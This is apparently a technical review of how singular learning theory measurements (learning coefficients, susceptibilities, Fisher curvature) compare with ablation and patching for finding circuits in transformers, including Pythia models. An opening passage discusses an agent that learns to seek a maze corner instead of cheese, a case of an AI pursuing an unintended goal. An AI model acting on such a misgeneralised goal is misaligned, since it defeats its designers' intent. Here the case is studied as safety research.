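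This is a better test than most, because the direction of the change followed from the theory and the phases were defined by the policy, independently of the LLC. But the regret curve already shows both transitions, so the LLC was again unnecessary for finding stages. During the third phase, the LLC declined in every run although the policy hardly changed. This is consistent with a preference for lower λ at equal regret, and may point to a change inside the network that doesn't show in its behaviour.

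Elliott and colleagues argue that this matters for AI safety, because a simpler policy can have more posterior probability than a better one if its extra regret is less than the difference in λ divided by n/log n. The LLC differs by about 203 between the last two phases. With n = 100,000 episodes, n/log n is about 8,700, so the mouse that heads for the corner would have more posterior probability if its extra regret were less than about 0.023, on a scale where reaching the cheese at once is worth 1. If training had stopped in the second phase, the designers would have had an agent that seeks the corner when they wanted one that seeks cheese.

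These figures depend on the scale of the rewards, which is arbitrary. Doubling every reward changes neither the task nor the best policy, but it doubles every difference in regret and halves the value of n/log n at which the posterior shifts from one policy to the next. Supervised learning avoids this problem because the probabilities that the network assigns fix the scale of the loss. To predict from the theory when an agent will change policy, someone would first have to find out from training runs which reward scale matches SGD's behavior.

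## Can the theory's tools find structure inside a trained model?

The LLC of a whole network can show that something changed between two checkpoints, but not which part changed or what that part does. Researchers have therefore restricted the LLC to single components and measured how a component responds when the training data shift slightly. Finding a known circuit with these measurements helps validate them. Finding a new one is stronger evidence that they are useful, provided that ablation or patching confirms the circuit. The evidence is strongest if the measurements also indicate what the circuit does, without researchers having to know beforehand.

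### The learning coefficient of a single head

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, split a network's weights into those of one component, v, and all the others, u. They hold u at its trained value u* and choose a data distribution q′, with loss L′. The refined LLC is the exponent with which the volume of nearby settings v satisfying

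L′(u*, v) − L′(u*, v*) < ε

shrinks as ε falls. One can keep the training distribution and restrict only the weights, or let all the weights vary and change only the data, or do both. The estimator is the same as before, except that the sampler moves only the component's weights and computes losses on examples from q′.

The refined LLC measures one part of a network with the rest frozen at its current values. This can mislead, because the values for the parts need not add up to the value for the whole. The loss (u+v)² from earlier has λ = 1/2. With u frozen, it is an ordinary square in v, so v alone also has λ = 1/2, as does u alone, and the two add up to twice the value for the whole model. For u²v² at the origin, the sum is too low. With u frozen at zero, changing v has no effect on the loss, so v alone has λ = 0, as does u alone, although the pair has λ = 1/2. The values for single heads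 are therefore not enough to tell whether two heads work together.

Wang and colleagues applied the measure to the two-layer language model whose training stages Hoogland and colleagues had described. The model has eight attention heads in each layer, which they first sorted without using the measure. They ablated each head by replacing its output with an average, collected the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most, and looked for patterns among them. Two heads attend to the previous token, one attends to the current token, and two are induction heads. They called the other eleven multigram heads because these mostly help to predict common sequences of three or four tokens, sometimes with gaps, such as "prevent … from".

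The refined LLC curves of the heads started out alike and then separated. A standard clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the head types. In the second layer, heads with a higher final value had memorized more multigrams, while the induction heads and a bracket-matching head had lower values. Wang and colleagues trust the order of these values but not the values themselves, and they say they could not have grouped the heads confidently using only data from the end of training.

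So the curves track a classification that ablation had established independently. The curves alone can show that two heads develop alike, but not that both copy repeated text. "Multigram head" is also a catch-all for heads that fit no other category, so a group of curves can match it more easily.

Changing the data gave more specific results. Code contains many repeated names and phrases, so Wang and colleagues expected the induction heads to have higher LLCs on code than on ordinary text, and the multigram heads to have lower ones. They found both. The two induction heads had nearly identical LLCs on ordinary text, but one had a much higher LLC on code, which suggested that it specializes in the kinds of repetition that code contains. When they ablated each head in turn, the examples where removing this head worsened predictions most did contain more punctuation and special characters.

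The two heads' curves on code also peaked several thousand steps apart, which suggested that the heads formed at different times. To check this, Wang and colleagues ablated each head in turn and tracked how much the model still gained from a long context. In both cases, the gain appeared around the time when the remaining head's curve peaked. The refined LLC therefore led to a new claim about two known heads, and ablation supported it. The evidence for the specialization in code is weaker than the evidence for the timing, because it consists of selected examples.

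### A circuit for multigrams

The same study reports a circuit that nobody had described before. A single attention head can predict simple multigrams, but predicting longer or nested ones may require combining heads in different layers. Wang and colleagues reasoned that learning to do this might displace what the heads had learned about simple multigrams. To test this, they needed data that contained only simple multigrams, so they used the predictions of a one-layer transformer, in which no head can build on another's output.

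Up to the third stage of training, each head's LLC on these data resembled its LLC on ordinary text. Then the two diverged, and the LLC fell much further for some heads than for others. The fall was unsurprising for the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, which were taking on other roles. But the LLC also fell for the first-layer multigram heads, although ablation showed that they helped to predict multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues concluded that these heads might have stopped predicting simple multigrams themselves and started passing information to the second-layer multigram heads.

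They tested this idea in several ways. At step 8,500, ablating one first-layer head mainly affected three-token sequences, such as those spelling "Fitzgerald" and "transient". At the end of training, ablating the same head mainly affected closing brackets, as did ablating a second-layer head that matches brackets. The prediction of "ago" in phrases such as "years ago" had moved from a first-layer head to a second-layer one.

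The strongest test used path patching, which changes what one component receives from another and leaves all other connections unchanged. On artificial sentences with nested brackets, Wang and colleagues replaced the first-layer multigram heads' contribution to the bracket-matching head with its average. This raised the loss, and the effect began at about the time they expected the change of role. With brackets that were not nested, the effect was small by the end of training. They believe this is the first circuit for nested brackets found in a transformer trained on natural language.

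Path patching tested only one receiving head on one kind of pattern. The broader claim that the multigram heads of both layers form a circuit rests on composition scores, which use the weights to measure how strongly a later head reads an earlier head's output. These scores rose during the fourth stage for every pair of first-layer and second-layer multigram heads. This suggests a circuit, but a connection in the weights may not affect the model's predictions.

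The circuit is still the best evidence for the refined LLC as a tool of discovery, because it was new and an intervention confirmed its central part. The LLC showed which heads had changed and when. Wang and colleagues supplied the hypothesis about simple multigrams when they chose the one-layer model as a source of data, and they learned about the brackets from the ablations. The LLC curves alone would have shown a fall in several heads without explaining it.

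### From a shift in the data to a covariance

The LLC estimator is unreliable where the loss slopes, and the weights may lie on a slope of the loss on code even though training has brought them near a minimum of the loss on the training data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid much of this problem in *Structural Inference* by studying the effect of changing only a small share of the data.

Let a fraction h of the data come from q′ and the rest from the training distribution. The loss becomes L + hΔL, where ΔL = L′ − L is the difference between the losses on the two distributions. In the posterior, the weight of each parameter setting w is then multiplied by exp(−nβhΔL(w)). *Patterning in Practice* describes this as probability draining from settings where ΔL is above average and flowing to those where it is below. Let f be any quantity that depends on w, and write ⟨ ⟩ for an average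 over the original posterior. The average of f after the shift is

⟨f⟩_h = ⟨f exp(−nβhΔL)⟩ / ⟨exp(−nβhΔL)⟩.

At h = 0 both exponentials are 1. The derivative of the numerator is −nβ⟨fΔL⟩ and that of the denominator is −nβ⟨ΔL⟩, so the quotient rule gives

d⟨f⟩_h/dh = −nβ (⟨fΔL⟩ − ⟨f⟩⟨ΔL⟩).

The bracket is the covariance of f and ΔL. Baker and colleagues divide by nβ and define the susceptibility as

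χ = −Cov(f, ΔL).

Estimating the susceptibility doesn't require retraining the network or sampling from the shifted posterior. Here f is the rise in the overall loss when only one head's weights vary, which is the same quantity that the refined LLC averages. The susceptibility is therefore closely related to the rate at which a head's refined LLC changes as the data change.

Suppose the sampler has produced four settings of a head's weights, with these invented losses:

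| Sample | Rise in overall loss, f | Loss on code minus overall loss, ΔL | Loss on token A | Loss on token B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The averages of f and ΔL are 0.25 and 0.57. Their covariance, the mean product of each sample's two deviations from these averages, is 0.0065, so χ = −0.0065. With nβ = 30, replacing 1% of the data with code should lower the average of f by 30 × 0.0065 × 0.01 = 0.00195. Calculating the change directly by reweighting the four samples gives a drop of 0.00194.

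In the extreme case, q′ is a single token in a single context, and ΔL is the loss on that token minus the overall loss. The same calculation gives a susceptibility of −0.0200 for token A and +0.0275 for token B. The perturbations that raise the overall loss also raise the loss on A steeply, which makes sense if the head helps to predict A. They lower the loss on B, as if the head normally made B less likely. Baker and colleagues call negative susceptibilities "expression" and positive ones "suppression".

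The second label can mislead. If a token's loss were the same in all four samples, the head would have no effect on it, but its susceptibility would still be +0.0125. This amount is the variance of f, and it is part of every token's susceptibility. Baker and colleagues subtract the mean over tokens and say this removes the common part, but susceptibilities already average zero over the training distribution, so the unaffected token stays at +0.0125. A positive value shows only that the token depends on the head less than the average token does.

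The formula in their code also differs from the covariance. It takes ⟨fΔL⟩ and ⟨f⟩ from a chain where only the head's weights vary, but ⟨ΔL⟩ from another chain where all the weights vary. If ΔL averaged 0.60 in that second chain, the estimate for code would change sign, to −0.1490 + 0.25 × 0.60 = +0.0010. The term from the second chain is the same for every head apart from a scale factor, so it can make heads look more alike than they are.

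The derivative describes how a posterior around a frozen checkpoint responds, and a network that went on training with more code might change differently. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) notes that the framework does not test whether this response is reproducible, since it involves no independent continuations of training to compare.

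### The response matrix

Baker and colleagues measured susceptibilities in the same two-layer language model. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several text collections, including code, legal opinions, patents and emails, and built a table they call the response matrix, with one row per token and one column per head. If several heads take part in one computation, the values in their columns should rise and fall together on tokens where the model uses that computation. To find such groups, they standardized the columns and analyzed each layer separately with principal component analysis, which extracts the strongest shared patterns of variation.

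The first component accounts for 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second. It involves all heads about equally and separates word endings, closing brackets and repeated text from spaces and the beginnings of words. Baker and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words. Part of this pattern may instead come from the term in the estimator that every head shares.

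The main result is the second component, which separates the five heads of the known induction circuit from the other eleven. There are 127 ways to split eight heads into two groups, so a perfect match in both layers is very unlikely to be luck. Among the tokens, the component separates repeated sequences from word endings. It accounts for only 1.8% and 0.4% of the variance, but this is 39% and 45% of what remains after the first component. Baker and colleagues also found the induction circuit in the second component of three more models they trained from different random seeds.

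This is a strong result for a method that had no access to the heads' attention patterns. But researchers already knew this circuit, and the evidence identifying its parts comes from earlier ablations. In new ablations, Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with the change in loss, token by token, for two heads and two text collections, and found negligible correlation. They take this to show that susceptibilities aren't redundant, but it also means that the ablations didn't support interpreting individual susceptibilities as "expression" or "suppression". They also found no consistent relation between susceptibilities and the heads' direct effects on the model's output. *Patterning* provides better support, because it reweighted training data along this component and sped up or delayed the circuit's formation as a result.

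The component yields a set of heads and a set of tokens. A reader who didn't know the circuit might well notice that the tokens repeat earlier text and conclude that these five heads have something to do with repetition. But the component doesn't show how the heads in the two layers work together, which is what makes them a circuit. Baker and colleagues also had help in interpreting the tokens, because they counted how many fell into six categories chosen beforehand, one of which was the induction pattern.

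The third component corresponds to known structure less clearly than the second does, according to Baker and colleagues. It has five heads on its positive side, including the three that Wang and colleagues had linked to brackets by ablation, and closing brackets stand out among its tokens. The component would have been hard to name without those earlier ablations, and the role of a fourth head is unclear.

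Baker and colleagues repeated the analysis with ten different draws of tokens and got similar components each time, so the components are not an accident of token choice. They name the quality of the posterior sampling as the main limitation. Following Wang and colleagues, they used a strong penalty, γ = 300, with nβ = 30. With these settings, a direction with curvature 1 contributes only 0.045 to an LLC estimate by the formula given earlier, although a constrained direction should contribute 0.5. The measurements therefore mostly reflect the steepest directions in each head.

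### Clusters of tokens in Pythia-14M

Some per-token results suggested that susceptibilities distinguish uses of the same word. In scientific papers, one head's susceptibilities for the token "to" fell into two separate groups, one for the ordinary English word and one for "to" as part of a typesetting command. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) looked systematically for such groups in Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model.

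They took 60,000 tokens from each of 13 text collections and described each token by a vector of its susceptibilities, one for each attention head. They subtracted each vector's mean, which removes the pattern that all heads share. Then they linked every token to its nearest neighbours and looked for sets of tokens with many links inside the set and few links leaving it. The algorithm starts from a random token, ranks the others by how easily a random walk along the links reaches them, and cuts the ranking where the smallest share of links crosses the cut. It then removes that set and starts again.

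This produced 510 clusters. Many separate different uses of the same token. An asterisk for multiplication and an asterisk for italics belong to different clusters, as do the bracket in "f(x)" and the bracket in a multiple-choice option such as "(a)". Other clusters group different tokens with the same function. One contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, and another contains letters used as variable names after a multiplication sign.

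A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the labels, and Gordon and colleagues reviewed them by hand. They also read 30 randomly chosen clusters more closely and found that in most of them a single theme described more than 90% of the examples. This is reasonable evidence that the clusters are coherent, but it is a lenient test of the labels, because both the language model and the reviewers saw the examples before deciding what they had in common. In a stricter test, a reader would see only the label and have to pick new members of the cluster from among similar tokens.

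Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. They counted a cluster as matched if some feature was unusually active on the cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on tokens from a random selection of other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. Gordon and colleagues regard this as validation that both methods recover similar structure, but they warn against overinterpreting the figure. Several features can be active on one token, while each token belongs to at most one cluster, so an unmatched cluster is not necessarily one the autoencoders missed.

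The features came from a different model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for Pythia-14M. The overlap therefore shows that two methods applied to two networks respond to some of the same regularities in text, which is a weaker result than both methods finding the same object inside one network. The figure would also be less impressive if a cruder grouping of the tokens, such as one based only on each token and the one before it, got about as many matches.

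Gordon and colleagues' explanation of the clusters implies the same limit. They treat next-token probabilities as a matrix of contexts and continuations, and decompose it into basic patterns, which they call modes. A token's susceptibility vector is a weighted sum of the network's responses to these modes, minus a constant, and the weights depend only on the data. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, so their vectors are close together. If the network does not respond to a mode, the vectors cannot separate tokens that differ only in that mode.

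On this account, two separate clusters show that the network is sensitive to the difference between two patterns. Gordon and colleagues go further and suggest that the two uses of a bracket involve different computational mechanisms. The vectors differ from head to head, which is some evidence that different heads matter for the two uses. But two networks that learned the same patterns by different algorithms could well produce the same clusters. The labels, the overlap with autoencoder features and the coherence of the clusters don't rule this out, because none of them involves an intervention. To test the claim about mechanisms, someone could ablate the heads that respond most strongly to one cluster and check whether the network's predictions worsen more on that cluster than on others.

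Gordon and colleagues took the 14M model's clusters and recomputed the tokens' vectors in larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters remained much better separated than random sets of tokens, again as expected if they reflect patterns in the text that all these models have learned. Clustering the larger models' own vectors gave fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, although larger models have presumably learned more patterns. Gordon and colleagues suggest this is because sampling is harder in larger models and distances between longer vectors are noisier.

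Of all these studies, this one comes closest to using the measurement alone to name what a network has learned. The algorithm grouped HTML tags, modal verbs and multiple-choice options without being told to look for them, and a reader can recognize these patterns by looking through the clusters. Work with sparse autoencoders had already found many such patterns, including a chain of clusters for the successive parts of an HTML tag. However, the names describe only the kinds of text the network responds to, not how it computes the response.

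### Networks trained on physical data

Physical systems often have a parameter that can be changed to shift the data distribution slightly, while text has no obvious one. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on 16 × 16 grids of occupied and empty sites. They filled each site with a probability called the density, which ranged from 0.35 to 0.6, and discarded grids where no connected path of occupied sites ran from bottom to top. Physicists call the existence of such a path percolation. They measured how the posterior average of the loss responds when the density changes.

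The susceptibility of the total loss was negative at densities below about 0.475 and positive above, and it shrank towards zero during training. Since 0.475 is the midpoint of the training range, this pattern reflects the model adjusting to the mixture of densities and gives no information about paths. Hitchcock and colleagues then counted only the loss at critical sites, those that must be occupied for any path to exist, given the sites the model has already seen. On this measure, the susceptibility was positive at every density and largest at low densities. They inferred that sparse grids make it easier to learn about paths, and models they retrained on sparser data did learn to produce paths sooner.

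Because the retraining is an intervention, it is a better test than a correlation with known structure. It confirmed a claim about which data help the model learn percolation, but the measurement identified no heads or circuits. The measurement also depended on a definition of critical sites that Hitchcock and colleagues took from their knowledge of the task.

Their other experiment does concern a part of the network. A transformer had to predict how particles in a box would move over a short interval, including their collisions. This system has no natural dial, so Hitchcock and colleagues made one. They chose a measurable property ψ(x) of a state x, here the total force of all collisions, and multiplied the probability of each state by exp(hψ(x)). Raising h from zero makes states with strong collisions more common. Differentiating as before gives

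χ = −Cov_w(f, Cov_x(ψ(x), ℓ(x, w))),

where ℓ is the loss on one state, the inner covariance runs over states and the outer one over sampled weights.

When only the attention heads' weights were allowed to vary, the susceptibility was positive early in training, which suggests that the heads handled collisions poorly. It turned negative just as the error on colliding particles fell rapidly. When all the weights were allowed to vary, it stayed flat, with no clear change of sign. Restricting the variation to the heads was therefore essential, and it was a natural choice because only attention can pass information between particles in this architecture.

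This also means that the result was predictable from the network's design. The error on colliding particles already showed when the ability emerged, and without an ablation, the only evidence that the heads were responsible is that the timing matches. A reader could conclude from the curve that the heads had learned to deal with collisions, but only because collisions were built into ψ.

Hitchcock and colleagues point out that most of the computation goes into sampling the weights, so a single run can test many candidates for ψ with little extra computation. A researcher could therefore try a long list of physical quantities and see which ones change sign during training. This would make the method more exploratory, but it would find only abilities related to something on the list, and a long list would raise the chance that some quantity changes sign through noise alone. Hitchcock and colleagues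 did not systematically study how the results depend on the sampler's settings.

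## Do these measurements add anything to probing, patching and curvature?

Most of the evidence so far comes from small networks, or from large ones in which nobody had separately worked out what the measured components do. It also doesn't rule out ordinary curvature as an explanation, because a rising LLC estimate may only reflect rising second derivatives. Ethan Ji, Wei Wang and Yizhou Sun of the University of California, Los Angeles address both problems in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They used interventions, without any geometric measurements, to work out a circuit in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Then they measured the loss around every component at all 154 published checkpoints and compared the results with ablation.

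### A circuit for closing brackets

The model reads a string of four types of brackets, nested up to 16 deep. Wherever a closing bracket comes next, the model has to predict that bracket's type. A simple algorithm solves this with a stack, a list of the brackets still open. It puts each new opening bracket on top and removes the top one when a bracket closes, so the top bracket always determines which type of closing bracket is correct. Each of the algorithm's intermediate variables has an exact value at every position, and researchers can look for these values inside the network.

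Pythia-1B is only moderately good at the task, predicting the correct closer at 59.5% of the scored positions. In 77% of its errors it predicts an opening bracket, which is usually a legal continuation too. If we compare only the four closers, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP (a block of neurons that processes each position separately), which makes 144 components. Ji and colleagues set each component's output to zero in turn. They also started from an ablated model and restored components one by one until it recovered 80% of its original contrast, the gap between its scores for the correct closer and a wrong one. Using attention patterns, probes and path patching as well, they assigned 26 components to five stages (layers count from zero):

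1. The MLP and all eight heads of layer 0 encode the current token.
2. The MLPs of layers 1 to 5 and three early heads update the stack.
3. Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 read which type of bracket needs closing.
4. The MLP of layer 11 turns that type into a closer.
5. The last three MLPs shape the final prediction.

To test this account, they found 24 directions in the activations that represent the contents of the stack and removed them from the outputs of the second stage. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, but stayed between 58.4% and 62.6% when they removed the same number of random directions. The account is incomplete, since keeping only the directions they had identified preserved 76% of the contrast. Still, this is much better evidence of a mechanism than most LLC studies of large models have had to compare their measurements with.

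### Splitting the estimate into curvature and the rest

There is good reason to expect geometry and ablation to agree, because changing a component's weights affects the rest of the network only through that component's output. Patching the changed output into the original network gives exactly the same predictions as changing the weights. Geometric measurements and ablation therefore disturb the same computation, though in different directions and by different amounts.

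Ji and colleagues measure the loss as the divergence of the disturbed model's predictions from the checkpoint's. This makes every checkpoint an exact minimum of that loss and avoids the slopes that can make LLC estimates negative. They measure movement in units of the typical size of the weights in each matrix. They accept a disturbance only if it hardly changes the predictions, which means that the divergence is at most 0.02 nats, the ordinary loss changes by at most 0.1 nats, accuracy changes by at most two percentage points, and no matrix moves by more than half the typical size of its weights.

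Now move a component's weights a distance r along a random direction, and average the loss over many directions and both signs. The odd powers of r cancel, which leaves

average loss = r²A + r⁴B + …

A is half the trace of the component's Fisher matrix, or half the sum of its curvatures. B is the coefficient of the quartic term, the first term that ordinary curvature leaves out. Halving r divides the quadratic term by 4 and the quartic term by 16, so subtracting four times the average loss at r/2 from the average loss at r cancels the quadratic term and leaves ¾Br⁴.

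The part of an LLC estimate that comes from curvature follows from the formula given earlier for a single direction. If the Fisher matrix has eigenvalues μ_i, it is

½ Σ nβμ_i / (nβμ_i + γ).

When nβ/γ is small, this is close to (nβ/γ)A, so the estimate is roughly proportional to the trace of A, which is the sum of the curvatures. When nβ/γ is large, every direction with enough curvature contributes about 1/2, so the estimate counts constrained directions. The estimate resembles λ only in this second case. For example, take two directions with curvatures 1 and 100. At nβ/γ = 0.001 the estimate is 0.046, almost all of it from the steeper direction. At nβ/γ = 100 it is 0.995, with about half from each.

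Ji and colleagues found almost nothing except curvature inside the region. When they moved weights by 2.5% of their typical size, the average loss was within 0.04% of the Fisher approximation. At nβ/γ = 10,000, where the estimate is well on the way from a trace to a count, the quartic correction was about 0.03% of the estimate. The correction can be much larger further out. It added 44% when one early MLP's weights at step 2,000 moved by 40% of their typical size, but chains for the MLPs left the region at this distance. In principle, λ can distinguish w⁴ from w⁶ where the Hessian cannot, but in Pythia-1B the estimate contained hardly any such information at the scales where its predictions hold.

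The count of constrained directions also kept growing as nβ/γ increased, about fourfold for each tenfold increase between 10,000 and a million, and faster after that. If a component had a definite number of constrained directions, the count would level off. Vaintrob argued from the singular values of weight matrices that real networks have no gap between directions that matter and directions that don't, and these Fisher spectra have no gap either. A count of a head's constrained directions therefore means little without the settings used to obtain it.

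### How far geometry agrees with ablation

At the final checkpoint, LLC estimates and zero-ablation ranked the 144 components similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.64 overall, 0.51 within the heads and 0.80 within the MLPs. Ji and colleagues made these estimates with a sampler that corrects its own numerical errors, and every chain passed the convergence checks. But nβ/γ was only 10, at the end of the range where LLC estimates follow the trace, and the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the Fisher trace. The result therefore shows that curvature agrees with ablation, but gives no reason to prefer an LLC estimate to curvature.

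On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and for the heads alone it was −0.18. The model is more accurate on these brackets than on the artificial ones (83.6% compared with 60.1%), so a lack of skill doesn't explain the drop. The natural sample is small, with 177 scored positions compared with 5,493 in the artificial sample, and nobody had established that the same circuit operates on natural text.

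The result also depends on how the noise is scaled. When Ji and colleagues applied noise of the same absolute size to all weights, instead of scaling it to each matrix, the correlations rose to 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. The new noise also differed in overall strength, which may explain part of the rise. Rescaling the weights wouldn't change the true λ, so a ranking this sensitive to the choice of noise is not a ranking by λ.

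For interpretability during training, it matters more whether a component's geometry and its ablation effect change together. Ji and colleagues compared changes between neighbouring checkpoints, controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The median correlation between changes in a component's Fisher trace and changes in its ablation effect was 0.51. The correlation was positive for 97% of components, and results were similar on a new batch of strings.

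Most of this agreement comes from changes across the whole model. Replacing each component's own ablation curve with the median curve of all 144 components barely changed the correlation, to 0.50. Using the curve of a randomly chosen other component gave 0.26. For 82% of components, their own curve fit better than other components' curves, so there is some component-specific information. But someone watching the trace of one head would mainly learn when the whole network was becoming more or less sensitive on this task, and little about that head.

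A component's trace can also change because weights elsewhere in the network change. To measure this, Ji and colleagues built hybrid models with some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. Weights after the component accounted for 44% of the changes in its trace, weights before it for 35%, and its own weights for 21%. Late in training, changes in the components' inputs raised the traces, although the components' own weights alone would have lowered them. A refined LLC also depends on the rest of the network, which is held fixed during the measurement, so one head's curve can bend even if the head itself isn't changing.

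The count, which is the quantity closest to λ, was more specific. At nβ/γ = 1,000,000, its changes had a correlation of 0.40 with changes in the component's own ablation effect and only 0.13 with the median curve. However, the correlation with the ablation effect was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit and 0.09 for the 26 inside it, whose roles the interventions had established.

Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grows in importance by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained, which raises the trace but not the count. Their appendix illustrates this with a model whose output is sθ plus noise of variance 1, with θ = 1. λ is 1/2 for every nonzero s, but setting θ to zero raises the expected loss by s²/2 nats, which is 0.005 for s = 0.1 and 50 for s = 10. λ measures how many directions the data constrain, and there is no reason to expect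 that number to measure importance.

### The near-perfect match

One geometric quantity, which Ji and colleagues call the gain Fisher, closely tracked the effect of ablating a component. It is the second derivative F, at g = 0, of the divergence caused by multiplying the component's output by 1 + g, so the divergence is about ½Fg² for small g. Across training, F had a partial correlation of 0.98 with the component's zero-ablation effect, and changes in F had a partial correlation of 0.97 with changes in that effect.

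This match is much less surprising than it looks, because a slightly negative g removes a little of a component and zero-ablation (g = −1) removes all of it. If the effect stayed quadratic all the way to g = −1, it would be 0.2 nats for a component with F = 0.4. The match shows that small and full ablations rank the checkpoints in nearly the same order, which is useful to know but doesn't test SLT. Once the gain Fisher was among the controls, the Fisher trace had almost no association left with ablation (0.02 for levels and 0.07 for changes).

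An ablation must replace an output with something, such as zero or an average. The gain Fisher needs no replacement value, which Ji and colleagues see as an advantage, but it still has the choice of zero built in, because scaling an output down moves it towards zero. Moving the output slightly towards its average would test a different direction and could give a different answer.

### Heads that cover for each other

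Much of the effect of the eight heads in layer 0 appears only when they are removed together. At step 32,000, removing all eight lowered the contrast by 2.80, while the drops from removing them one at a time added up to only 0.078. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of their individual ablation effects. The correlation between the summed traces and the effect of removing all eight heads together was 0.03.

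Measuring parameters one at a time can miss a role they play jointly. Let f = a + b − ab, with a = b = 1. Setting either parameter to zero leaves f at 1, but setting both to zero makes f zero. If u = a − 1 and v = b − 1, the squared error relative to the starting output is u²v². As we saw, each parameter alone has λ = 0 for this loss, although the pair has λ = 1/2.

Measuring the geometry of the whole group is of limited help. At the final checkpoint, the joint LLC estimate for the eight heads was 3.90, while their separate estimates summed to 4.14. For a quadratic loss, the joint value can't exceed the sum, because separate measurements count shared constraints more than once. But ablating heads together often does more damage than the sum of their single ablations, as it did at step 32,000. A joint estimate slightly below the sum therefore doesn't show whether removing the group would do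 far more damage than the single ablations suggest. Single ablations don't show this either, but a researcher who suspects that heads form a group can ablate them together.

Ji and colleagues did find a signal beyond curvature for pairs of components. They scaled two outputs slightly at the same time and measured the part of the joint response that neither output could produce alone. Across training, this quantity had a median correlation of about 0.15 with the extra effect of ablating both, after controlling for the pair's Fisher matrix. The median correlation was 0.05 for matched pairs not chosen for a role in the circuit. The difference appeared on three fresh batches of strings, so it is probably real, but the signal is far too weak to identify which pairs interact. The measurement also involved no LLC sampling.

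### Where the sampler went

Ji and colleagues also ran the usual SGLD estimator on every component at every checkpoint, then checked where the chains ended up for five components and the full model at four checkpoints. By the end of a chain, the typical weight had moved by 4.76 times its typical size. For the full model at the final checkpoint, the mean loss on closing brackets rose from 1.379 to 10.562 nats. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens would give 10.83, so the chain was sampling networks that had lost nearly all ability to do the task.

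The noise was responsible. At each step it was about 100,000 times as large as the term that pulls the weights towards lower loss. Without that term, the mean loss was 11.594.

These runs used an unusually low nβ of 1.77 and a very weak penalty, so Ji and colleagues repeated them with the standard settings of the software that most LLC studies share, with the penalty γ at 100 and nβ at 636 or 1,700. Again, no chain ended inside the region. The weights moved by about three times their typical size at the smaller step size and seven times at the larger. The loss term was strong enough to fine-tune the model on the bracket strings, so the average loss fell below its starting value and the LLC estimate became negative. This happened in at least 21 of the 24 combinations of component and checkpoint, and the median estimate was −172 at the smaller step size and the lower nβ.

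The negative estimates are partly due to the choice of loss. Pythia-1B learned from general text, so its weights are not at a minimum of the loss on artificial brackets. A chain that used the model's own training data would start where the loss is flatter. Different data would not change how far the weights moved, because the noise alone explains that distance.

Raising the penalty doesn't solve this. Keeping weights within 5% of their typical size would require a γ of about 700,000, and the loss would then hardly influence the samples. No intermediate γ seems useful at the values of nβ in these runs, so Ji and colleagues impose the region directly.

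When they sampled from the actual loss inside the region, the samples passed their checks only where the loss barely altered the samples' distribution. There, the estimate is just the trace plus a small quartic term. In a separate trial with more careful chains, failures were concentrated at nβ of 100,000 and above. They had more success drawing weights from the Gaussian distribution that the Fisher matrix implies. At nβ/γ = 10,000, all these draws stayed inside the region and the estimates agreed with the Fisher spectrum, with a median ratio of 1.002. The quartic correction of 0.03% comes from the same draws. A sampled estimate can therefore move from the trace towards the count while staying near the trained network, but this one relies on the curvature to generate its samples. The counts at higher settings come from the spectrum alone.

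### The same arithmetic for other experiments

The table estimates how far noise moves the weights under the settings published in other studies. Each SGLD step adds noise of variance η, the step size, so after s steps a weight that the loss does not constrain has moved by about √(ηs). The penalty limits this movement to 1/√γ.

| Experiment | Step size | Steps | γ | Movement from noise alone | Movement with the penalty |
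|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, one head, first settings | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 160 | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Pythia-1B, standard settings | 10⁻⁵ | 160 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Carroll and colleagues, regression transformers | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4,000 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Lau and colleagues, two-layer transformer | 10⁻³ | 200 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Lau and colleagues, ResNet18 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 | 1 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
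| Lau and colleagues, largest deep linear networks | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

In Pythia-1B, a movement of 0.038 was about three times the typical weight, so the typical weight is about 0.013. Smaller networks usually have larger weights, so the same movement disturbs them less. But a movement of 0.45 is large for most networks, which suggests the objection also applies to smaller models.

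An estimate can be right even when the weights move a long way. They are supposed to move freely in some directions, and λ is low because of those directions. The chains on deep linear networks moved about as far as those on Pythia-1B at standard settings, yet they recovered the known coefficients. But the loss must hold the weights back in the constrained directions, and in a direction of curvature c it has time to do so only if ηs × nβ × c is at least about 1. For one head under the first Pythia settings, this requires a curvature of about 140. For Carroll and colleagues, who used nβ = 30, a curvature of 0.17 is enough. They also chose their step size from a range in which it hardly affected the estimate. This is reassuring, because a chain that drifted steadily out of its valley would give higher estimates at larger step sizes.

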